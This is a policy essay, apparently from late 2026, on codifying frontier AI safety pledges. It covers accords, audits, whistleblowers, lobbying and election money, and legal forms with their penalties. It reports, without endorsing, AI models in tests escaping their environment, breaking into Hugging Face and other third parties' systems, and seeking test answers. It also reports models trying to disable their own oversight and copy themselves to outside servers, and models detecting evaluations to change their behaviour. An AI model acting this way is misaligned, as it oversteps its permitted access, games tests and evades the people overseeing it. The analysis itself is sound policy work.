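Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical threats, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The promise about break-ins followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into third parties'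 systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The outside audit goes further than anything in the Seoul text, but the companies kept much of the control over it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. As with the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act, a company with weak controls could pass, because the auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended". The wording quoted at length in news reports also contains no deadline and no duty to publish the auditor's findings.

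The 2026 accord is vaguer about future law than the 2023 pledge. In 2023 the White House promised to pursue binding obligations. The accord's signatories agreed only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and committed to the steps regardless. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

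Of the three pledges, this one is closest to the situation Maxwell and colleagues modelled, because most of the leading companies are offering modest restraints while lawmakers consider stricter ones. The pledge has not ended the campaign for a law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (December 4, 2026) reports several bills and drafts in Congress, some bipartisan, but no consensus on what a final law should contain. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Congress had to legislate because Nvidia's chief executive, who signed the accord, "cannot be trusted".

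AP's article covers what the companies had promised, but not whether any of them had yet appointed an auditor or a board committee. If a company doesn't volunteer that information, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it has failed to act or has acted without saying so, which is the same difficulty Wang and colleagues had with the 2023 pledge.

### Wording a pledge so that outsiders can check it

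Wang and colleagues recommend that a pledge specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. The 2023 commitments, for example, included "protecting children" but gave no way to weigh conflicting evidence. Meta earned the point for its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A pledge should also fit each company that signs it. Asking Palantir to protect the weights of frontier models achieved little if it had no such models. The July 2023 version of the White House pledge had a similar flaw, because its promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any company had already released. A company behind the leaders could have kept improving its products without the pledge covering any of them. In September the White House changed the comparison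 to each company's own most advanced model. A 2024 pledge against AI-generated sexual images went further by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties, because they run different platforms.

Third, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publicly report, perhaps six months after signing, what it did to keep each promise and whether it did anything it would not have done otherwise. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments alongside its actions. The researchers praise the format but do not accept the page as proof that Anthropic has met its commitments.

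With a few changes, the accord's promise of an outside audit could follow all three recommendations. Each company that trains frontier models could promise to appoint, by March 31, 2027, an auditor with no other business ties to it. The auditor would test whether outsiders can get the company's best model to help with a listed set of attacks, and the company would publish the auditor's name, methods and findings by September 30. Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips, could sign a narrower version for the models it trains itself. Some companies would probably refuse to sign because others could catch them breaking such a promise, but legislators could copy most of it into a bill.

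## Bringing the safety argument to lawmakers

A legislator who wants to copy a pledge into a bill must first convince colleagues that the danger is real, and AI companies hold most of the evidence. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies wrote that their employers held substantial unpublished information about what their models could do, how well their protections worked and how serious different risks were. The companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments. What lawmakers learn therefore depends on who informs them, and those accounts usually leave something out.

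### The routes from a safety team to a legislature

Legislators often learn about published test results second-hand. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), included a supporter's statement that advanced models in controlled testing had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers. The statement leaves out which models did this, how often, and what instructions the testers had given them. Without those details, a legislator can't tell whether the behaviour is likely in ordinary use or appeared only in an artificial setting.

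A former employee can supply such details and also explain which tests a company didn't run. In the spring of 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* (2026) reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from unnamed sources, in which the department picked someone else during his onboarding. Either way, the centre lost a director who had worked at two of the companies whose models it tests. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology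 (NIST), then became acting director.

Testing agreements let government staff examine a model themselves. The American centre announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* (2026) reports that the centre had by then renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Britain's institute had relied on the Bletchley promises, which some developers were reportedly slow to keep.

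An agreement gets findings to officials, but not necessarily to Congress. In *CAISI Letter*, US senator Budd (2026) calls for more of the centre's research and cites its evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. An American agency can probably criticise a foreign company publicly more easily than it can a domestic one that volunteered access and could withdraw it.

Expert syntheses, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, do not depend on any one company. California's expert working group produced a similar review for the state. Such a review can help lawmakers judge how strong the evidence is overall, but it can cover only what companies have disclosed, and a sponsor looking for support may prefer something more vivid. Lieu and Moran's announcement cited two recent incidents and an opinion poll, but no expert synthesis.

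Private briefings can produce action within days. In June 2026, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy raised concerns with the White House, which led to a government letter to Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026). Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way around the safeguards on the model Fable 5. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the government imposed strict export controls on a Friday night and that Anthropic then took its models offline entirely.

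The officials had learned of a specific weakness but, if Anthropic is right, had not learned or had not accepted that models already on the market carried the same risk. They also had other reasons to distrust the company. The White House said Anthropic had given an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos, its most advanced model. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the two sides "just speak in different languages".

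A well-placed official can sometimes explain safety concerns in terms other policymakers understand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took his concerns about Mythos and the financial sector to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that she was receptive and helped reopen communication with Anthropic.

Public testimony leaves a record that others can challenge, but legislators still have to separate expertise from advocacy. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer recalls a hearing where former senior officials sent by a cryptocurrency exchange mixed helpful information with points that suited the company.

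Lobbyists have the most regular access to lawmakers. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. Many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, two experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral. He had been known as a critic of the technology industry, but he then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Lobbyists in this role tell lawmakers what a company wants, and pass on its safety team's findings only when they help the company's case.

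### Employees who speak past their employer

Thirteen current or former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed the Right to Warn letter on June 4, 2024. Six signed anonymously. The signers explained that ordinary whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal to create.

They asked companies for four things:

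1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial retaliation for it.
2. An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. A culture in which staff can raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

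California's Senate Bill 53 adopted parts of the first two requests in 2025. It protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act doesn't protect employees who go to the public, so it leaves out most of the third and fourth requests.

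Exactly two years after the letter, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It included whistleblower protections for AI employees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Timing and resemblance connect the draft to the letter. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that lawyers at DLA Piper thought the draft's rules for frontier developers drew on the state laws. If the letter influenced Congress, it may have been through California. But whistleblower clauses are common in American regulation, and a drafter could have included one without knowing about the letter.

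In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that OpenAI opposed. Newsom vetoed it. He signed a less strict bill, Senate Bill 53, a year later, but this doesn't show that the employees changed his mind.

The influence of "Pacing the Frontier", a staff letter of July 2026, is just as uncertain. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for slower development. The shared phrase suggests a connection, but neither it nor the timing can establish that the letter persuaded him.

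Someone who resigns to give a warning gives up a job, which lends the warning some credibility, and the resignation can reach a large audience quickly. In September 2026, a researcher left Anthropic and wrote publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the response in Washington to this warning and Amodei's essay. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

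Trump's reply points to a problem for anyone in the industry who raises the alarm. Listeners can treat an executive's warning as a commercial tactic. A commercial motive is less plausible for an employee who has resigned, but that person may no longer have access to the evidence and may have promised not to disclose it.

### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking abilities, with its normal restrictions relaxed. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal software server and reached the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers store and share AI models. OpenAI initially said the models were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no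 sign of changes to the public models on its platform.

Several sponsors cited the break-in when they introduced bills, but the dates show that some of the drafting came before it. Most of these dates come from Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 4 | Obernolte and Trahan release the draft from which they later take the FRONTIER Act |
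| July 13 | Date on the posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI identifies its models as the intruders |
| July 23 | Sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |

The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act had a draft ready before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the break-in can't be why they wrote it. It gave them an example for a bill they already wanted, and it may have influenced when they introduced the bill. The Next Web wrote that the timing was "not a coincidence". The Stop Rogue AI Act is more likely to have been a response, since its sponsors announced it in September and cited the break-in, but the dates alone don't show when they began work on it.

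An incident has several advantages over an argument in persuading lawmakers. The victim was another company, which disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI identified the cause. Lawmakers therefore didn't have to rely only on a developer's interpretation of its own tests, which had been one weakness of Anthropic's warnings. They could also describe the event in a sentence. Within days, Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed on it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026)). By August 6, after Anthropic and Meta had made their own disclosures, Lieu was citing the continuing hacks to argue that Congress should pass his bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

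But the same incident can lead lawmakers to different remedies. Lieu and Moran wanted developers to keep a working way to shut models down, and the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order its use. Obernolte and Trahan's bill relied on audits. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards and guidance for organisations that need to find and control AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, presents that bill as a way for businesses and federal agencies to see dangerous agents inside their own networks. That could help a future victim, but making a developer's tests safer is a separate problem.

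Even the Kill Switch Act is an imperfect match. The Next Web reports that the bill doesn't let the government intervene over red-team tests in controlled conditions, and OpenAI's models were in an internal test when they escaped. A court would probably not call the conditions controlled once the models had reached another company's systems, but a developer could dispute when the exemption ended.

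The political effect was real but limited. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that no bill from Obernolte and Trahan's package had reached the House floor. In November, a cross-party group of representatives co-led by Moran formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus plans to assess AI malfunctions quickly and advise Congress on how to respond, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting. That change fits the events of the summer, but the report doesn't establish that they caused it.

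### The regulatory-capture objection

The public may reasonably distrust safety arguments from companies with a stake in the law. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, and did not approach anyone working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influencing policymakers through particular mechanisms. With this definition, each premise of the objection can be examined separately.

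The safety argument starts from the claim that the companies' interests differ from the public's. The Right to Warn letter, written by AI company employees, says their companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Some of the experts thought that certain companies also cared about public safety, but a company can care about safety and still prefer rules that cost less to follow.

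The objection also depends on companies having effective ways to influence policy. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts described agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and solutions lawmakers consider. They described direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. Wei and colleagues list Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments as examples of agenda-setting, because some experts feared that such promises would set the terms for regulation. They add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

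A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), looked for signs of influence in news coverage. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* (2026), the researchers identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture and compared the methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. This strengthens the evidence that companies try to influence policy, but it is weaker evidence that they succeed, because news articles about lobbying rarely show what a law would have contained without the lobbying.

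The hardest premise to establish is that the influence makes policy worse. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. They worried mainly that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, the most familiar form of the accusation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. It warns that other groups with something to lose from AI, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, could also sway a central regulator.

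One former congressional staffer mentioned a commercial motive for codification, because a law requiring what a company already does puts the new costs on its rivals. Supporting a law for this reason may be self-interested without being regulatory capture. If the law makes a careless company test for biological weapons risks, its more careful rival and the public both gain. The charge of capture is stronger when the existing practice is inadequate and the law makes it harder to demand more.

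The interviews aren't enough to determine how common each case is. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers finished before any American state had passed a frontier AI law.

Defenders of industry involvement reply that developers alone have much of the evidence. Wei and colleagues accept that companies can give regulators expertise and insight into the technology that they would otherwise lack. But this dependence can also lead to regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. A company can then choose what to share. One expert cited OpenAI, which published less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

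The reply shows that lawmakers need access to the companies' evidence, but not that they should accept the companies' interpretation of it or let the companies draft the law. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, with independent funding. The June 2026 House draft would have moved in that direction. Broadband Breakfast reports that the draft offered CAISI $300 million over three years and gave licensed auditors full access to developers' records, staff and systems.

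It also matters who pays for the expertise. One of the experts said that some government roles have no public funding and need an outside sponsor, which can be a company. The former staffer said that extra technical expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That may be because the technical experts spot unworkable rules or because they share the industry's assumptions, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which.

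### Money and the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also spent heavily to influence elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wanted a single, light national approach to regulation. Its early donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that its advertisements would discuss subjects such as the economy and immigration, and might not mention AI.

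In February 2026, Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First, which supported candidates who wanted stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) later reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta concentrated on state elections, with $20 million for a California super PAC and $45 million for another committee.

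NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives these totals for the two main networks after the November elections. Two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
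| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's success rate was higher, at 85% against 59%, but it had backed many candidates in safe seats. Both networks also largely avoided directly supporting candidates in the general election, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how many results either side changed.

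The most expensive test came that June in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had been the lead sponsor of the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Groups that favoured AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him, including over $13 million from a committee in the Public First network. Employees of AI companies gave his campaign more than $450,000.

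Bores lost to Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39% with most votes counted. Groups motivated by AI had spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, so his loss does not by itself show that the industry defeated a regulator. Lasher also had the backing of the retiring representative, the governor and Michael Bloomberg, who put in at least $10 million. A prediction market put Bores's chance of winning at 10% when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% the day before the vote. Some observers thought the attacks had helped him by making him better known.

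Leading the Future may have hoped its victory would deter other candidates from supporting regulation. But OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take instructions from either of the AI companies that had taken an interest in the race.

The November elections went better for supporters of regulation. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's, won House seats with help from Public First. In South Carolina, Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham lost despite more than $4.1 million from Leading the Future's network. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

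Spending on AI safety probably does not explain most of this. Democrats won large majorities in both chambers, and an NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Those opinions may influence legislators more than either network's advertisements did.

Money can still buy access, which is more useful for blocking a bill than for passing one. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56, according to Lau and colleagues, so they would need four Republicans even if every Democrat voted for the bill.

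## Choosing the legal form

Supporters of a federal law may not have the votes to pass it, but existing law gives officials some power over a company that breaks its safety commitments. Legislators who can pass something new can choose from five other forms and combine them.

| Form | Example | What the regulator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Cases over deceptive statements; contracts | Prove that a statement was false or that the company broke a contract |
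| Duty to publish a framework and follow it | California's 2025 act | Compare the company's conduct with its own text |
| Broad duty filled in by a code | The EU's AI Act | Judge whether the company's measures are good enough |
| Fixed technical requirements | The shutdown capability in California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 | Write the right rule, keep it current and test for it |
| Independent audit | The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | License the auditors and watch over their independence |
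| Approval or emergency suspension | Medical device approval; the same federal bill | Decide on individual models, sometimes within days |

The legal forms can be compared by how each would treat the promise "we will not release a model above threshold X until protection Y is in place". In this example, X is a certain level of help to a novice making a biological weapon, and Y is a filter that outside testers have failed to get past. A company with $20 billion in yearly turnover has a model above X. The filter will not be ready for another 90 days, but a rival is about to release a similar model and the company wants to release its own now.

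### Enforcing a promise under existing law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the first White House pledge, argued that this power covers the pledge. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. The FTC considers the overall impression a statement leaves on a reasonable consumer, so a few hedging words may not protect a company. The states have almost identical powers.

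The commentary identified two promises as specific enough to enforce immediately: to test models for a list of risks, and to report what the models can and cannot do. Other promises are harder to break because they use words such as "developing" and "prioritizing". The FTC would also have to show that a statement mattered to consumers, and a company could argue that few people choose a chatbot for its policy on biological weapons. Even if the FTC wins, it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It gets an order and can seek a fine if the company breaks it, though many state laws allow penalties sooner.

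In the example, the company would take a legal risk if it released the model while the promise was still on its website. But deception law concerns the statement, so the company could probably withdraw the promise and release the model the next day. A rival that had never made the promise would not face this risk.

The commentary predicted that the FTC would probably enforce such pledges. In September 2026, the FTC confirmed an investigation into AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over alleged unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). As of October 1, it had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). It then demanded marketing materials and documents about incidents and safeguards, which would let it compare what the companies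 did with what they told customers (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before. Such claims can rest on many kinds of conduct, so neither action shows that a court would enforce a safety framework.

Enforcement also depends on the priorities of whoever runs the FTC. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan aims to limit enforcement theories that may impede innovation, while preserving the FTC's power over deceptive practices. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement about companies that distort their models' answers for undisclosed purposes. The proposal also treats the conduct as deception, but it has little to do with whether a company kept a promise about dangerous capabilities.

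A contract can bind a company more tightly because the company can't change it alone. A government department buying AI services could include the promise in its terms and cancel the purchase if the company released the model early. But the company can decline the business, and outsiders usually can't enforce a contract they didn't sign. Contracts can also weaken a safety law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract with a frontier developer.

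### Making a company follow its own framework

California's act lets the company write the standard and the Attorney General enforce it. The state needs relatively little technical knowledge for this, and companies can improve their methods without waiting for a new law.

The company in the example would break the law by releasing the model with its promise unchanged, but it could lawfully weaken the promise first. On March 1, its managers could amend the framework so that Y applied only to models far above X. They could release the model on March 2 and publish the new text, with a justification, by March 31. Nobody outside the company would have to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The company would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release, and it could not mislead the public about following its framework, so careful readers might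 notice the change before March 31. Requiring a notice period before any weakening would close most of this gap.

This form can also discourage precise promises, because the Attorney General can more easily prove in court that a developer broke a commitment to a numerical threshold than a commitment to "appropriate" protections. A developer that makes the vaguer commitment takes much less legal risk, even if its models are more dangerous.

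### Broad duties and fixed requirements

The EU's AI Act puts the basic duties in the statute. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. A code of practice supplies the detail and is easier to revise than the act.

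The company could not escape this duty by deleting the promise, but it could release the model without Y if it showed that other measures, such as admitting only vetted customers, reduced the risk enough. This flexibility helps when a company finds a better protection than the one it first planned, but it is a weakness if the regulator has too few experts to challenge a poor substitute, or if industry dominates the writing of the code. Schuett and colleagues recommend leaving more of the detail to the regulator when industry controls a standards body and neglects harm to others.

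A legislature could instead write X and Y into the law. For example, if a model helped novices complete at least 10% more steps of a harmless stand-in task, the law could ban its release until its filter had withstood 200 hours of attacks. The company then couldn't lower the standard or argue for a substitute. But it could lawfully release a model without testing the filter if the model helped novices complete only 9% more steps, or if it was dangerous in a way the task didn't measure.

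Companies can also prepare for a fixed test. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software recognised an emissions test. With AI, this could happen even if the company is honest, because Rost notes that recent models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

Existing laws rely on a fixed threshold for the amount of computing used in training. Schuett and colleagues describe training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) give an example in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* of a risk that such a threshold can miss. In October 2025, DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although American government testing had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

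Requiring a specific technology can be as contentious as setting a number. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to build a full shutdown capability into their models. Critics said this was technically infeasible and would hinder open-source development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Two kinds of audit

A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, and an adequacy audit checks whether that framework is adequate. Under the federal bill, the company in the example would need both if it and its affiliates had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

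A compliance auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so it should report a breach if the company releases a model in violation of that framework. But if the company amends the framework first to allow the release, the auditor could give it a clean report. An adequacy auditor, which judges whether the framework itself is good enough, could object in either case, which is the main argument for having one. Outside auditors can also supply expertise that a government has trouble hiring.

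However, the bill would judge a company's protections adequate if they were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company could defend a higher risk by claiming larger benefits. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The summary mentions no automatic ban on release if an assessment is critical but finds no imminent catastrophic risk.

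Audits fail most easily when auditors depend on the companies they judge. Each developer would hire its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill provides for government licensing of auditors and a yearly report by Congress's audit office on whether they are independent of the AI industry. These measures might reveal that auditors have come to serve the industry, but someone would still have to act on the report.

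### Approval before release and suspension afterwards

Under an approval system, the company would have to wait until a regulator agreed that Y was in place. The main advantage is that the company would have to show that the model is safe before the public is exposed to it. If the law covered only public release, the company could still use the model internally, and some of the dangers of theft and loss of control would remain.

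American medical device regulation shows that approval can work when the regulator understands the product. Rost gives it his highest rating for accountability, because the Food and Drug Administration reviews devices before sale and can withdraw authorisation afterwards. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices that used AI, but none used generative AI. Most were narrow systems whose performance the agency's reviewers could assess. A frontier model has far more uses to examine, so careful review might be slow, and an inexperienced regulator might approve models it didn't understand.

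Emergency suspension requires fewer decisions but leaves less time to make them. Under the federal bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and renewing the final order would require a new finding. The developer could request an expedited hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. The sudden restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 suggest that it is worth having a written procedure before a crisis.

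If the law relied on suspension alone, the company could release its model without Y and continue until the government acted. The Secretary might learn about the danger too late, especially if the model weights had already been stolen. The power to suspend works better alongside audits and incident reports, from which officials can learn when to use it.

### What breaking the promise would cost

The table shows the largest penalty the company could face for one violation lasting 90 days, assuming the release broke the law in question.

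| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Total over 90 days | Share of yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's act | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| Federal bill, ordinary breach | $1 million per violation per day | $90 million | 0.45% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly turnover | $600 million | 3% |
| Federal bill, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | $900 million | 4.5% |

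California's maximum penalty equals about 26 minutes of the company's turnover. Legislators cut it from $10 million while considering the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, those caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

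If releasing 90 days early earned the company an extra $200 million, it would still profit after paying the maximum penalty in California or for an ordinary breach of the federal bill. In the EU, the expected penalty would exceed the gain only if the chance of paying the full $600 million were more than one in three. For a breach of an emergency order, the chance would have to exceed 22%.

Courts and regulators may impose less than the maximum fine, or find several violations in one release. A company also risks private lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Still, the size of the fine matters less if the company can avoid breaking the law. In California, it could avoid any penalty for this conduct by amending its framework before release.

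### Principles or detailed rules

Schuett and colleagues distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, from principles, such as "drive at a reasonable speed." With rules, companies know in advance what they must do, and enforcement is usually cheaper, but rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt more easily and leave companies free to invent better protections. They also create uncertainty, and the regulator has to judge each case.

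Schuett and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum and recommend choosing a point on it for each requirement. They would specify now which information developers must report. They would keep the duty to have thresholds and protections fairly abstract, because the risks were changing, good tests did not yet exist, and experts disagreed about which protections suited which capabilities. In the example, the law would require the company to set an X and a Y without specifying what they should be.

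The case for flexibility depends on developers having a general duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and on regulators and independent experts watching closely how they meet it. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. California adopted much of the flexibility but set no acceptable level of risk, and it dropped a proposed outside audit before passing the act. If the act proves weak, that will not show that flexible principles fail under strong oversight.

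The most doubtful assumption in Schuett and colleagues' argument is that regulators can judge a company's safety measures much more easily than they can write detailed rules for them. That is plausible, but judging the measures takes skilled staff who stay in their jobs, and the American testing centre lost two leaders between spring and July 2026. If a regulator lacks such staff, a company bound only by a principle decides for itself what is acceptable. A crude rule might then work better, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules may be preferable if their assumptions fail.

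Later work has not settled whether regulators should choose detailed rules or principles. Pistillo's 2025 proposal for a shared list of component skills would make detailed rules easier to write. Karnofsky, after helping to run a company under a fairly specific policy, warned in 2026 that rigid rules can require the wrong protection. The history of nuclear power gives his worry some support. American regulators began with detailed rules, which did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and moved towards principles from the 1990s. But they had started with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology first. AI regulators start with less expertise than the industry, so Schuett and colleagues expect them to begin with principles and add rules as they learn.

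These arguments apply more strongly to the choice of X and Y than to procedure. A legislature doesn't need to understand biology to require a named decision-maker, a published test result and notice before a company weakens a protection. It could put those duties in the statute now and let a regulator update the technical thresholds.

### Whether codification freezes weak standards

Writing current practice into law may preserve its faults. Stelling and colleagues rated the existing frameworks poorly, and a legislature that has just passed a law may be slow to revise it. A weak law could also replace a broader promise, since the 2023 White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation replaced them.

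The usual reply is that a law sets a minimum. Companies remain free to do more, but a company under commercial pressure can't do less. Anthropic's withdrawal of its general pledge to pause strengthens this reply, since it showed that a company can abandon even a prominent voluntary promise.

How reliably a law secures a minimum level of safety depends on its form. California law requires a large developer to have a safety framework and follow it, but the developer can weaken the framework. The EU's duty to mitigate risk is harder to avoid because it does not depend on what the developer writes in its framework. A fixed technical requirement sets the clearest minimum, though that minimum may become too low as models improve.

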